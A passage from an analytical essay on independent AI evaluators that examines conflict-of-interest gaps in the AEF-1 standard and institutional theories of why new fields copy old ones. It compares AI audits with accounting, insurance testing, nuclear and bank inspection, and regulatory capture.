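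The most obvious gap is that the checklist's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, just finished a consulting contract with it, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

This has already affected real checklists. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the employment question was no, even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR went further than the question required and disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same document, which is why Bak-Coleman could report this. In another case he describes, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR worked on a report covering OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier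 job.

Another gap is that Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's stake. Two American heart associations that write medical guidelines are stricter. They count ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and an expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in 2025 and OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

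He also objects that donors to an evaluator can hold stakes in AI companies without anyone having to disclose them. This matters most for nonprofits that refuse the companies' money, since they depend on donors. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could lose money from a damaging report, even if nobody at the company speaks to the evaluator. An evaluator may also hope that the company will invite it back. AEF-1 has no remedy for that, and disclosure would hardly help, because nearly every evaluator that relies on a company for access is in the same position.

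An evaluator who conceals a pending job offer arguably breaches the general duty in section 2.4 of AEF-1, even though no question mentions job offers, because the offer is surely a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. But this duty relies on the judgment of the person with the conflict. Specific questions are useful because people tend to think their own conflicts are unimportant.

Some of the gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could make the employment question cover a period of several years and extend the ban on control to direct competitors. The gap on donors' holdings is harder to close because an evaluator may not know what its donors own. Bak-Coleman noticed that nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI and that about a third are self-citations, although medicine has a large literature on conflicts of interest. His criticism is fair, since the standard's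 subject is mostly not technical. The Forum has had only days to respond to his second article.

### How much do evaluators agree on?

Closing every gap in AEF-1 would make evaluators more independent without making them better at evaluating. To evaluate better, they need shared knowledge, and they have less of it than people might assume from their certificates.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines what it would take to turn "AI assurance" into a profession. It defines assurance as ways of measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and telling others about it. The study draws on interviews with 15 people who worked in auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training. They broadly agreed that the purpose of assurance was to check claims about performance and risk, and that practitioners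 needed technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience in managing risk.

The interviewees disagreed about how much of each a practitioner needed, how to apply it, and who should certify people. Some wanted standards to make the work consistent, while others found that standards in practice narrowed what they could examine. Certification had support, but some interviewees doubted that it would make practices more uniform or effective. Groves and colleagues concluded that the field must settle its scope, core practices and required skills before it can become a profession. They recommended certificates in separate tracks, because auditing AI in finance requires different knowledge from auditing social media.

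Fifteen interviews can show that practitioners disagree, but not how many hold each view. The study also suggests that the field's vocabulary is unsettled. Groves and colleagues define a third party more strictly than usual, as a reviewer with no contractual relationship with the company it reviews. By that definition, much of what is called third-party evaluation of frontier models would be second-party work, though they acknowledge that the line is often unclear in practice.

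Published research on AI audits is similarly scattered. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together and how the system fits its surroundings. Aircraft makers must have such audits, because a plane can crash even when each component passes its own test. The reviewers gathered 4,259 documents and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or described an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals came in more than 28 forms, from scorecards to mobile apps.

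A field with settled methods would have more people using them and fewer inventing new ones. Davis and colleagues also found that these audits fall well short of what older industries expect, such as independent outsiders who follow a recognized standard. Their review is a limited guide to the field in late 2026 because they searched in November 2024, left out formal ISO and IEEE standards, and covered only one type of audit. Fewer than a third of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, so the review is a better guide to medical and hiring software than to the models METR tests.

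Some researchers are trying to produce agreement deliberately. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, a project that uses the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They can change their minds without having to defer to the most senior participant. The organizers registered their plan in advance and invited people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice.

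In June, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) included a systematic review of evaluation practices whose findings were already being used in an ongoing Delphi study, apparently the same one. The reviewers warned that they had relied on highly cited work and might have underrepresented newer or marginal views. If the first list omits a practice, the experts may never get to vote on it. Even a well-run Delphi study measures only what experts believe, and experts can agree and still be wrong, as physicians once were about bloodletting.

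Governments have produced the most practical guidance so far. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI, the British member, announced the network's first best-practice document in July 2026, at an event in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is meant for third-party evaluators and takes them through an evaluation in order:

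1. Decide what the evaluation is for, and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose an existing test that measures this, and check that it isn't too easy for the best models and that its questions haven't leaked into their training data.
3. Write down how to run the test and score the answers, and compare any automatic scoring with human judgments on a sample.
4. Try to bring out the model's full ability, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.
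5. Run the test, keep track of the results and look for errors in the setup.

This advice would help a new evaluator avoid many common mistakes, but it covers only automated tests that somebody else has already built. The network left out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous things, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also left out how to interpret the results. The advice therefore doesn't cover much of what METR, Apollo and SecureBio do.

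Like the librarians' cataloguing rules, these steps make it easier for competitors, or an AI agent, to take over the work. The network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. Evaluators have the least written agreement on the judgment that might support a profession, such as deciding whether a good score means a model is safe. UK AISI has also reported that network members did not settle which measurements evaluators should prioritize or how much of their methods they should share.

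### The contest for the work

The three skills that Groves and colleagues' interviewees listed belong to different occupations. Machine learning researchers have the technical knowledge, lawyers have the legal fluency, and consultants and accountants have the experience with risk. Each group can therefore argue that AI evaluation is a branch of its existing work.

Research nonprofits have the strongest claim to the difficult technical work. They also wrote AEF-1 and the open letter on embedded evaluators, which gives them influence over what "independent" means. The letter's condition against other significant business with frontier AI companies is a reasonable protection for readers. But like many of the rules Larson studied, it can also protect the people who wrote it, because it would exclude many of the nonprofits' richest competitors. Accenture, for instance, helps its clients adopt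 Anthropic's models.

Consultancies and certification firms have a different idea of what makes an evaluator trustworthy. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary, Avani Desai (2026) argued that a White House agreement with AI companies has a giant loophole. The piece includes the line "Who audits the AI auditors?", nearly the same question Senator Barkley put to the accountants in 1933. Fortune disclosed that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Requiring accreditation would give firms like Schellman an advantage over a nonprofit that has never applied for it, but accreditation would not by itself show which of them was better at finding a dangerous ability.

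Law firms, unlike the other two, can offer attorney-client privilege, which can keep the results of an evaluation out of court when lawyers do the work as part of giving legal advice. BNH.AI, a firm founded in 2020 by a lawyer and a data scientist and later renamed Luminos.Law, examined clients' AI systems for legal and technical risks. A company that fears lawsuits may be more willing to let its lawyers look for serious faults under this protection. But the public learns nothing from a privileged report, and a lawyer's duty is to the client. Wilensky saw this danger in a strong orientation toward clients.

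Government institutes don't need to sell anything, and they can use classified information that private evaluators can't see. They also write guidance for their competitors, as the network's document shows. But governments can change the institutes' aims or budgets, and the institutes are unequal among themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined Kenya's part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents. Kenya's access came through the exercise, and the public record did not show how long it would last or whether Kenya could renew it. An institute in that position might take part in a joint test but be unable to repeat it or continue the work later.

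Some proposals would stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, however, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

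For now, the companies have the most say, because they control the workplace where evaluators must get access to the actual tasks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported that its member firms' internal teams assess a model's abilities and safeguards, and that outsiders can confirm or supplement that work "where appropriate". A company that decides what is appropriate can buy a certificate for its management system, a privileged report from its lawyers or a review that METR will publish. It could call any of these an outside assessment, but the public would learn much about the model only from the METR review.

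## Why do new fields copy established ones, and whom do AI evaluators copy?

Companies bought certificates from certification firms, privileged reports from lawyers and published reviews from accountants long before anyone trained a large language model. New fields often borrow such arrangements from established ones. A borrowed arrangement may improve the work, or it may reassure people whose support the new field needs. Sociologists have mostly studied the reassurance, because it can explain why organizations keep adopting practices that nobody has shown to work.

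### Formal structure as a display

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations keep adding formal structure when it seemed to have so little effect on the work. Charts, departments and written procedures are supposed to coordinate what people do, but researchers kept finding that employees broke the rules, managers never carried out their decisions, and inspections were too vague to control anything.

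They answered that a society has shared ideas about what a proper organization contains, such as a personnel department or a set of safety rules. They called these ideas myths because people accept the practices as rational without checking their results, though a myth in this sense can be true. An organization that adopts such a practice looks responsible and finds it easier to raise money, while one that doesn't may look negligent, even in court.

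One of their examples is the economic forecast. A company's forecasts can help persuade investors to back its plans even if nobody reads or believes them. If the plans fail, the managers can point to the forecasts as proof that they were careful. An AI company could use an outside evaluation in the same way after an accident.

These displays can interfere with the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations usually cope by decoupling, or adopting a formal structure or policy for show while daily work goes on unchanged. Managers leave the work to professionals without looking closely at how they do it. Organizations also replace measurable goals with easier ones, so a hospital aims to treat patients rather than cure them. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Since a real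 inspection might upset that assumption, organizations try to keep inspections few and ceremonial.

The theory applies best where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan noted that customers can inspect a car and reject it, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Schools therefore depend more on having certified teachers and approved courses. AI evaluators are more like schools than carmakers, because few of their readers can check a report.

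In AI evaluation, decoupling could happen at the AI company or at the evaluator. A company could admit evaluators and then decide on releases just as it did before. The 2023 pilots, as METR describes them, came close to this, since nobody formally expected the results to affect the release. An evaluator could adopt the outward form of an audit, with a standard, a checklist and a formal opinion, while its testing stayed as improvised as before. Outsiders would need to know how the company makes decisions to detect the first kind, and how the evaluator works to detect the second.

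Meyer and Rowan also thought that an organization loses legitimacy if it openly admits that its structure doesn't fit its work. METR's experience doesn't match this prediction well, since the press still presented it as an independent monitor two years after it turned down the title of auditor. But METR was correcting other people's description of its work, which is easier than admitting that its own methods had failed.

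The 1977 article presents six propositions and many illustrations but does not test the propositions. It leaves open whether decoupled organizations serve society badly. People who have publicly committed to a structure may work harder behind the scenes to make it succeed.

### Three pressures to be alike

Meyer and Rowan explained why an organization resembles the society around it. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), asked why organizations in the same field grow alike, even when their managers try to change them. They called the process institutional isomorphism and described three pressures behind it. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organizations that control something others need. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which tempts organizations to copy each other. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn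 the same habits in the same schools and take them from job to job.

They turned these pressures into hypotheses about when organizations will become alike. Several of them yield predictions about AI evaluators.

The more an organization depends on another, the more it should come to resemble it, especially when the first has few alternatives. Evaluators of unreleased models depend on a handful of companies for access, so their staff, tools and ideas of a reasonable risk should drift toward those of the companies. Evaluators and companies already share software and hire from each other. However, an evaluator might hire from an AI company because that is where the experts are. A better test would be whether evaluators that need access drift further toward the companies than those that test only downloadable models. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

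DiMaggio and Powell also expected an organization that was unsure which methods would work to copy others it thought successful, whether or not they were. On this view, AI evaluators would borrow most where their own methods are weakest. An evaluator trying to show that a model has no hidden aims has much less evidence to point to than one that scores a model's answers to biology questions, so it has more reason to adopt the language and format of financial auditing.

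Unclear goals should also lead new fields to copy established ones. An AI evaluator may be trying to warn the public, help a developer fix its product, or give an insurer a number, and these aims can conflict, even over whether to publish. Copying an established profession lets the evaluator put off choosing between them, because the profession has already chosen an aim. That aim may be a bad fit. In financial auditing, for example, a company can get a clean opinion on its accounts while making a product that kills people.

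DiMaggio and Powell's normative hypotheses predict that organizations become more alike when their staff share an education or belong to the same associations. AI evaluators have no standard degree, but members of the AI Evaluator Forum should become alike quickly, with AEF-1 as the common pattern. Consultancies and accounting firms should take longer to converge with them because they have their own schools and associations. DiMaggio and Powell also thought that a field converges faster when it has few organizational models to copy, and AI evaluators currently have several.

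### How founders win acceptance

In these theories, organizations mostly respond to pressure. Aldrich and Fiol (1994), in *Fools rush in?*, looked at founders of new industries, who have to create some of the expectations that others will later follow. These founders have to raise money from skeptics and recruit people whom nobody has trained. Aldrich and Fiol thought such founders lack cognitive legitimacy, as in Suchman's account, and also sociopolitical legitimacy, because officials and the public haven't accepted their work as proper.

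Their advice begins inside the organization. Founders should describe the new activity in familiar terms and tell a consistent story about it, since they can't yet point to a record of success. Next, they should get their competitors to agree on a common design and act together, because customers find it hard to trust an industry whose members all do different things. After that, they have to deal with older industries, which may attack the newcomers or vouch for them. Finally, they should work with schools and governments, so that courses cover the activity and laws allow for it.

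AI evaluators have done some of this. They use the familiar word "audit", AEF-1 is an attempt at a common design, and insurers could become useful allies. Older industries are less likely to be hostile than in most cases, because accounting firms can enter the market themselves. But those firms might win acceptance for a form of AI evaluation that suits accountants better than research nonprofits.

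Aldrich and Fiol admitted that their argument was speculative, because hardly anybody had studied industries that failed. If the founders of failed industries also told consistent stories and formed associations, those steps may not explain why other industries succeeded. Their advice also barely covers whether the new activity works, so a founder could follow all of it while selling a useless product, as long as customers were slow to notice.

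### What happened when researchers tested the theories

In an early and much-cited study published in 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker examined how 167 American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform made cities hire by examination instead of political favor. Some states required it, and cities there adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread slowly. At first, features such as the size of a city's immigrant population helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, but later they didn't. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities had been trying to solve particular problems, while later ones adopted the reform because people had come to expect it of a well-run city.

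Because the other explanations failed, Tolbert and Zucker inferred that the later cities wanted to look proper. Their statistics can't show this directly, and a later city might equally have waited to see whether the reform worked. The contrast between states is more solid and suggests that a legal requirement can quickly spread a practice among organizations that have no particular use for it.

*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to examine what they did with total quality management, a program for finding and reducing errors, after adopting it. Early adopters adapted the program to their own needs and gained efficiency, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy. The results supported the paper's prediction that closer conformity would go with more legitimacy and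 less efficiency.

They also found that early on, hospitals whose partners had adopted the program were more likely to customize it, while late adopters with such partners were more likely to conform. The same network can apparently spread practical knowledge at first and expectations later. AI evaluation is at an early stage and its leading organizations are closely connected, so by this account they should still be learning from each other. That may change once customers and officials have a fixed idea of what an evaluation looks like.

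The standard version can also become more attractive than its results deserve. For *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*, Zbaracki (1998) interviewed people in several organizations that had adopted such programs. Managers heard success stories, built their own programs on them and then passed on the favorable parts of their experience, so the next managers heard an even rosier account.

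*Does isomorphism legitimate?* (Deephouse, 1996) found that commercial banks whose strategies more closely resembled those of other banks had more legitimacy with regulators and the media, even after accounting for the banks' age, size and performance. This is good evidence that conformity and legitimacy go together, but regulators may have had a sound reason beyond conformity itself. An unusual bank can be riskier, or at least harder to examine, in ways that its recent performance doesn't reveal.

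In *An Examination of Differences Between Organizational Legitimacy and Organizational Reputation*, Deephouse and Carter (2005) distinguished legitimacy, which is acceptance for meeting society's expectations, from reputation, which is how an organization compares with others. Conformity improved American banks' legitimacy. Better financial results improved their reputation, but did not make banks that were already performing well any more legitimate. If evaluators are like banks, an evaluator that is already good at finding dangerous abilities might improve its reputation by getting better at it, but would gain more official acceptance by looking like an auditor. The comparison is limited because banks publish their profits and no one publishes a comparable score for evaluators.

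All of these studies except the one on civil service reform are mainly about organizations that had a choice. In 1999, Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed how articles in leading journals had used DiMaggio and Powell's theory. They found that researchers wrote about imitation far more than its place in the original theory would justify, and neglected coercion. Researchers often saw that organizations had become alike and called it copying, without checking whether a powerful customer or agency had pushed them all in the same direction.

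Coercion can also be indirect. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) followed personnel practices in 52 American organizations and found that the civil rights laws of the 1960s led them to adopt formal grievance procedures for nonunion employees. The laws mainly prohibited discrimination, but they made any arbitrary treatment of employees look improper, and a grievance procedure was a visible way for employers to show they were fair. A researcher who looked only at the employers might have thought they were copying a management fashion.

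Mizruchi and Fein's complaint is a useful warning about AI. If several companies sign agreements with outside evaluators within a few months, they may be copying each other because nobody knows how to govern AI models. Or they may all be worried about the same bill in Congress. The two explanations predict different behavior, since a company that fears a law might stop if the bill fails.

### Borrowing from the accountants

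AI evaluators borrow from several older systems of inspection. How well each system worked depended partly on the conditions around it, which are harder for AI evaluators to copy than the procedures.

| Original | Legal authority | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Standard | Object of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Listed companies must buy one | Investors, who can sometimes sue the auditor | Accounting and auditing rules | Accounts for a finished year |
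| SOC 2 security report | None, but large customers ask for it | Customers, and possibly the accounting firm | Published criteria | Controls at a date or over some months |
| Product testing for fire insurers | At first none, later often building codes | The insurer, when a building burns | Product safety standards | A fixed product design |
| Nuclear resident inspection | The regulator can enter the plant and shut it down | The plant's operator and the public | Limits in the plant's license | A plant that changes slowly |
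| Bank supervision | The regulator can see the books and issue orders | The bank's owners and the deposit insurer | Capital and other banking rules | Loans and deposits, which can change quickly |

The most ambitious borrowing is from financial audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, nonprofit and for-profit, check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would also examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of unreleased models, because a test of one model can't show whether the company guards that model well or listens to its safety staff.

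Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much to rely on an audit. Accountants similarly distinguish a full audit from a more limited review. At the lower AI levels, an auditor's conclusions are mostly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines more of the company than at level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter, but nobody can yet perform an audit at level 3 or 4.

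Level 4 would require more than financial auditing, the model it copies. A financial auditor promises reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no serious misstatement, and auditing rules state that a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud. Asking more of a field with weaker tools is odd, though level 4 is a research aim and the risks may justify a higher standard. Meyer and Rowan warned that an organization that promises reform makes its present structure look inadequate. That might be healthy for AI audits, because readers of a level 1 report should know how much it leaves out.

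Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. But listed companies must by law buy their audits from a firm registered with the accounting board, so a firm that loses its registration loses that business. As with the software engineering exam, accreditation would matter much less if AI companies didn't need an accredited auditor.

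AI evaluators therefore mostly lack legal authority. AI companies usually grant confidential access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Liability is also weak. Shareholders have sued accounting firms over bad audits for decades, but the recommendations for AI auditors include legal protection for good-faith work. Brundage and colleagues would make that protection depend on following best practices, and they want to avoid cases where nobody is liable for harm. Some protection is sensible because a company could threaten a critical researcher with a lawsuit. But fear of lawsuits was one reason for accountants to be careful, and protection would weaken that incentive for AI auditors.

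AI auditors also lack the accountants' settled standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) compares AI auditing with auditing in finance, healthcare and software, where auditors have established tools, measures and expertise. It quotes Michael Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". An auditor can check a business's accounts only if somebody has first recorded its transactions in an agreed way. AI developers often don't keep equivalent records because they regard documenting their training data and tests as slow and optional, so the evidence an auditor needs may never have existed.

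Even with good records, AI auditors would have to deal with models that change. A company's accounts for last year are final, so a financial auditor can spend months on them and the opinion will still apply to the same figures. An AI company can change a model, its safeguards or the software around it at any time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when any assumption stops being true. Slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, would be reviewed periodically, and software would monitor the rest continuously. This part of the proposal looks least like a copy, and it resembles how the early hospitals adapted the quality program to their own needs.

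### Security certificates and insurance

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents used in business, borrows from two other sources. The AI Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for such agents, introduced it in 2025. The standard covers areas including security, privacy, reliability and safety. An outside firm checks a company's agent and safeguards against it, and the company must repeat the technical tests every few months to keep its certificate. People at the AI Underwriting Company also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two proposals are not independent.

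The certificate resembles a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on how a software company protects its customers' data. No general law requires SOC 2 reports, but many large companies won't buy from a supplier without one. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a certain date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also checks whether they worked over a period of months. A company with good rules that nobody follows might pass a Type 1 but should fail a Type 2. That gap between rules and practice is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling.

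AIUC-1 has more of the supporting conditions than a frontier audit does. Customers can demand the certificate without waiting for a law. The standard is written down, and a customer service agent's job is narrow enough for a tester to try to make it leak data or promise a false refund. But the agent changes whenever its supplier updates the underlying model, so the tests are worth repeating.

Insurance adds a party that loses money when the evaluation is wrong. The best-known precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894, when insurers were worried about fires from electric wiring. Its engineers tested products, and insurers could later check whether the approved products had burned. An insurer of AI agents could learn in the same way from frequent small losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an employee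 of UL Solutions, the successor to Underwriters Laboratories, among its authors.

It could learn very little about a catastrophe that way. There would be no past losses from which to set a price, and insurance policies normally have a maximum payout, so even a terrible mistake would cost the insurer only that much. Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, so that companies know what their policies cover. AIUC-1 therefore has a plausible way to become accurate about ordinary failures of business software, but its certificate would be poor evidence that the model behind the agent couldn't help someone build a weapon.

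### Inspectors who stay

An audit or a certificate normally involves visits. Embedded evaluators stay longer, and their closest precedents are in nuclear power and banking.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It usually places at least two at each site and moves them after some years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Federal rules require the plant to give them an office and prompt access, and forbid its employees to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors work for the government and can report problems to the commission, which has the power to close the plant.

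Nuclear inspectors also know what to look for. A plant's license contains numerical limits, for example on how much cooling water may leak before the operator has to act, and the reactor changes little from year to year. An evaluator embedded at an AI company has no comparable list. It may see a safety team lose an argument about whether to release a model, but it has no agreed rule for judging whether the team was right.

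Bank supervisors are an intermediate case. The agencies that supervise the largest American banks keep a team of examiners assigned to each one, often working inside the bank. Examiners have a legal right to see the bank's books, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. Capital rules require a bank to have a minimum amount of its owners' money at stake. But a bank's condition can change faster than a reactor's. Customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on a single day in March 2023, and it failed the next day.

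Bank supervisors are probably the better comparison for AI, because they have to judge managers and plans as well as equipment. Nuclear inspectors do some of this too, but an AI company, like a bank, can take on a new risk by making a decision in a meeting. An embedded evaluator is useful in such cases because they can hear about the decision before the company has written its official explanation, and can talk to the people who disagreed.

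The private embedded evaluator lacks the legal authority that both kinds of inspector have. It enters under an agreement with the company. If it finds something alarming, it may be able to publish, complain or leave, depending on the terms, but it can't order the company to stop. Liability hardly makes up for this. Government inspectors are seldom personally liable for their mistakes but have official powers, while private auditors have fewer powers and more legal liability. An embedded evaluator could easily end up with neither official powers nor much liability.

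Inspectors in older fields have failed despite having authority and access. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of a reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The damage had developed over years, and the resident inspectors at the site had missed the danger. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors saw many of its problems but acted too slowly. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed. An AI company could address slow responses by agreeing in advance what will happen when an evaluator objects. Preventing missed dangers is harder because it requires evaluators who understand what they see.

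### Saving time or going through the motions

The main argument for borrowing is that AI evaluators don't have time to do anything else. Accountants took about eighty years to get their audit, while the companies that AI evaluators examine release important models several times a year. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI needs to import the best practices of mature industries quickly. They also point out that some of the hardest problems already have working solutions. For example, companies show secret information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems, under contracts that control who sees what. An AI company that says it can't show outsiders anything confidential therefore has to explain why it can show such information to its financial auditors.

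Borrowing also gives a new field lessons it would otherwise have to learn from its own disasters, such as the need to rotate inspectors or require a Type 2 report. Even a structure adopted for show can become useful. An employer may set up a grievance office to look fair, but employees can still use it to complain. Similarly, an evaluator that a company admits for publicity might still find a problem.

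The argument against borrowing from established fields is that their visible parts are the easiest to copy. An evaluator can issue a report with an assurance level on the cover long before anyone has settled how to measure what it covers. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Meyer and Rowan would expect outsiders to go along with this. Accrediting agencies, boards and governments often accept credentials at face value, because checking them would be expensive and might reveal that the people who relied on them had been careless.

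The hospital study suggests that both sides may be right, but at different times. If AI evaluation develops as the quality program did, the first evaluators to borrow from auditing will do so because they need a way to handle confidential evidence or state how confident they are. Later evaluators may do so because customers require them to fill in an assurance level on a form. This would be more worrying for AI than for hospitals, which had long experience of treating patients before they adopted a quality program. AI evaluators might adopt a standard format while they were still working out how to do the tests.

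Some practices are safer to borrow than others. A rule that evaluators must move to another company after a few years can do some good even if the science of evaluation is poor, because it deals with friendship and ambition, which are much the same in every field. Confidentiality contracts are also fairly easy to borrow. Assurance levels are riskier because they describe the quality of the evidence, and a reader who knows the term from accounting may trust the tests more than they deserve.

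## What happened to auditors and raters in other industries who depended on those they judged?

Rotating inspectors and signing confidentiality contracts are ways to manage evaluators' dependence on the companies they judge. Accountants, credit raters and factory auditors have worked under this dependence for decades, and some of their failures became major scandals. We can't tell from scandals alone how often dependent auditors are wrong, but in several of these trades researchers have measured how far dependence shifts the findings.

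### What capture means

An overseer is captured when its judgment bends toward the interests of those it oversees. People usually credit the idea to the economist George Stigler, although his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it, whereas most people had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it.

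Subsidies attract newcomers who want a share, so Stigler expected any industry or occupation with enough political power to seek limits on entry rather than money. The board that regulated American airlines, for example, had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler tested his theory statistically on the truck weight limits that every state had in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and faced less competition from trucks. Concern for the road surface can't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

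Stigler's rule was too sweeping. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a later, milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a regulation may make people safer and still favor established companies. Drug approval is an example, since large companies can more easily afford to prove that a drug works.

Stigler wrote about governments, but private auditors can also be swayed by the companies they judge, and through more channels than politics. Fees are the obvious one, because a company that dislikes a verdict can hire another auditor. Companies can also control information. An overseer may know only what the company shows it and lack the means to examine that skeptically, or the company may overwhelm it with complicated documents. The overseer's staff may be lenient if they hope to work for the company later. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010,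 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Companies can also influence the standards themselves, so an honest auditor may apply a weak rule correctly and find nothing wrong.

The remaining channel is shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Experiments support the psychology behind this. People trust members of their own group more even when a researcher has formed the groups at random, and trainee Swiss officers trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Kwak also reports that when staff of a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive mistook one of the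 bank's regular government supervisors for a visitor, and the supervisor replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Cultural capture is very hard to prove, and harder to study than fees. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators could give respectable reasons for trusting banks, and a bad outcome doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable at the time. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* and adds that nobody has data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

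### The price of an honest report

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how strong the pull of a fee can be. Suppose an auditor discovers that a client's accounts are false. If it reports this, it loses the client. If it approves the accounts anyway, it keeps the client but risks a penalty, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of other business. An auditor that cares only about money will be honest only if

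chance of detection × penalty > value of keeping the client.

Suppose the client pays 1 million a year and the auditor has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values money due in a year at 90 percent of the same sum today. Next year's fee is then worth 0.9 million today, the following year's 0.81 million, and so on. If the client would otherwise stay forever, these fees add up to 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 9 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty must therefore exceed 90 million, ninety times the annual fee.

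| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to keep the auditor honest |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | More than 18 million |
| 20 percent | More than 45 million |
| 10 percent | More than 90 million |
| 1 percent | More than 900 million |

The model exaggerates in some ways. An auditor has costs, so when a client leaves, it loses only its profit from that client, not the whole fee. If profit is a fifth of the fee, the 90 million falls to 18 million. Clients also leave for other reasons, and many auditors would tell the truth even if it lost them money. But the last row is worrying for credence goods, where detection is rare.

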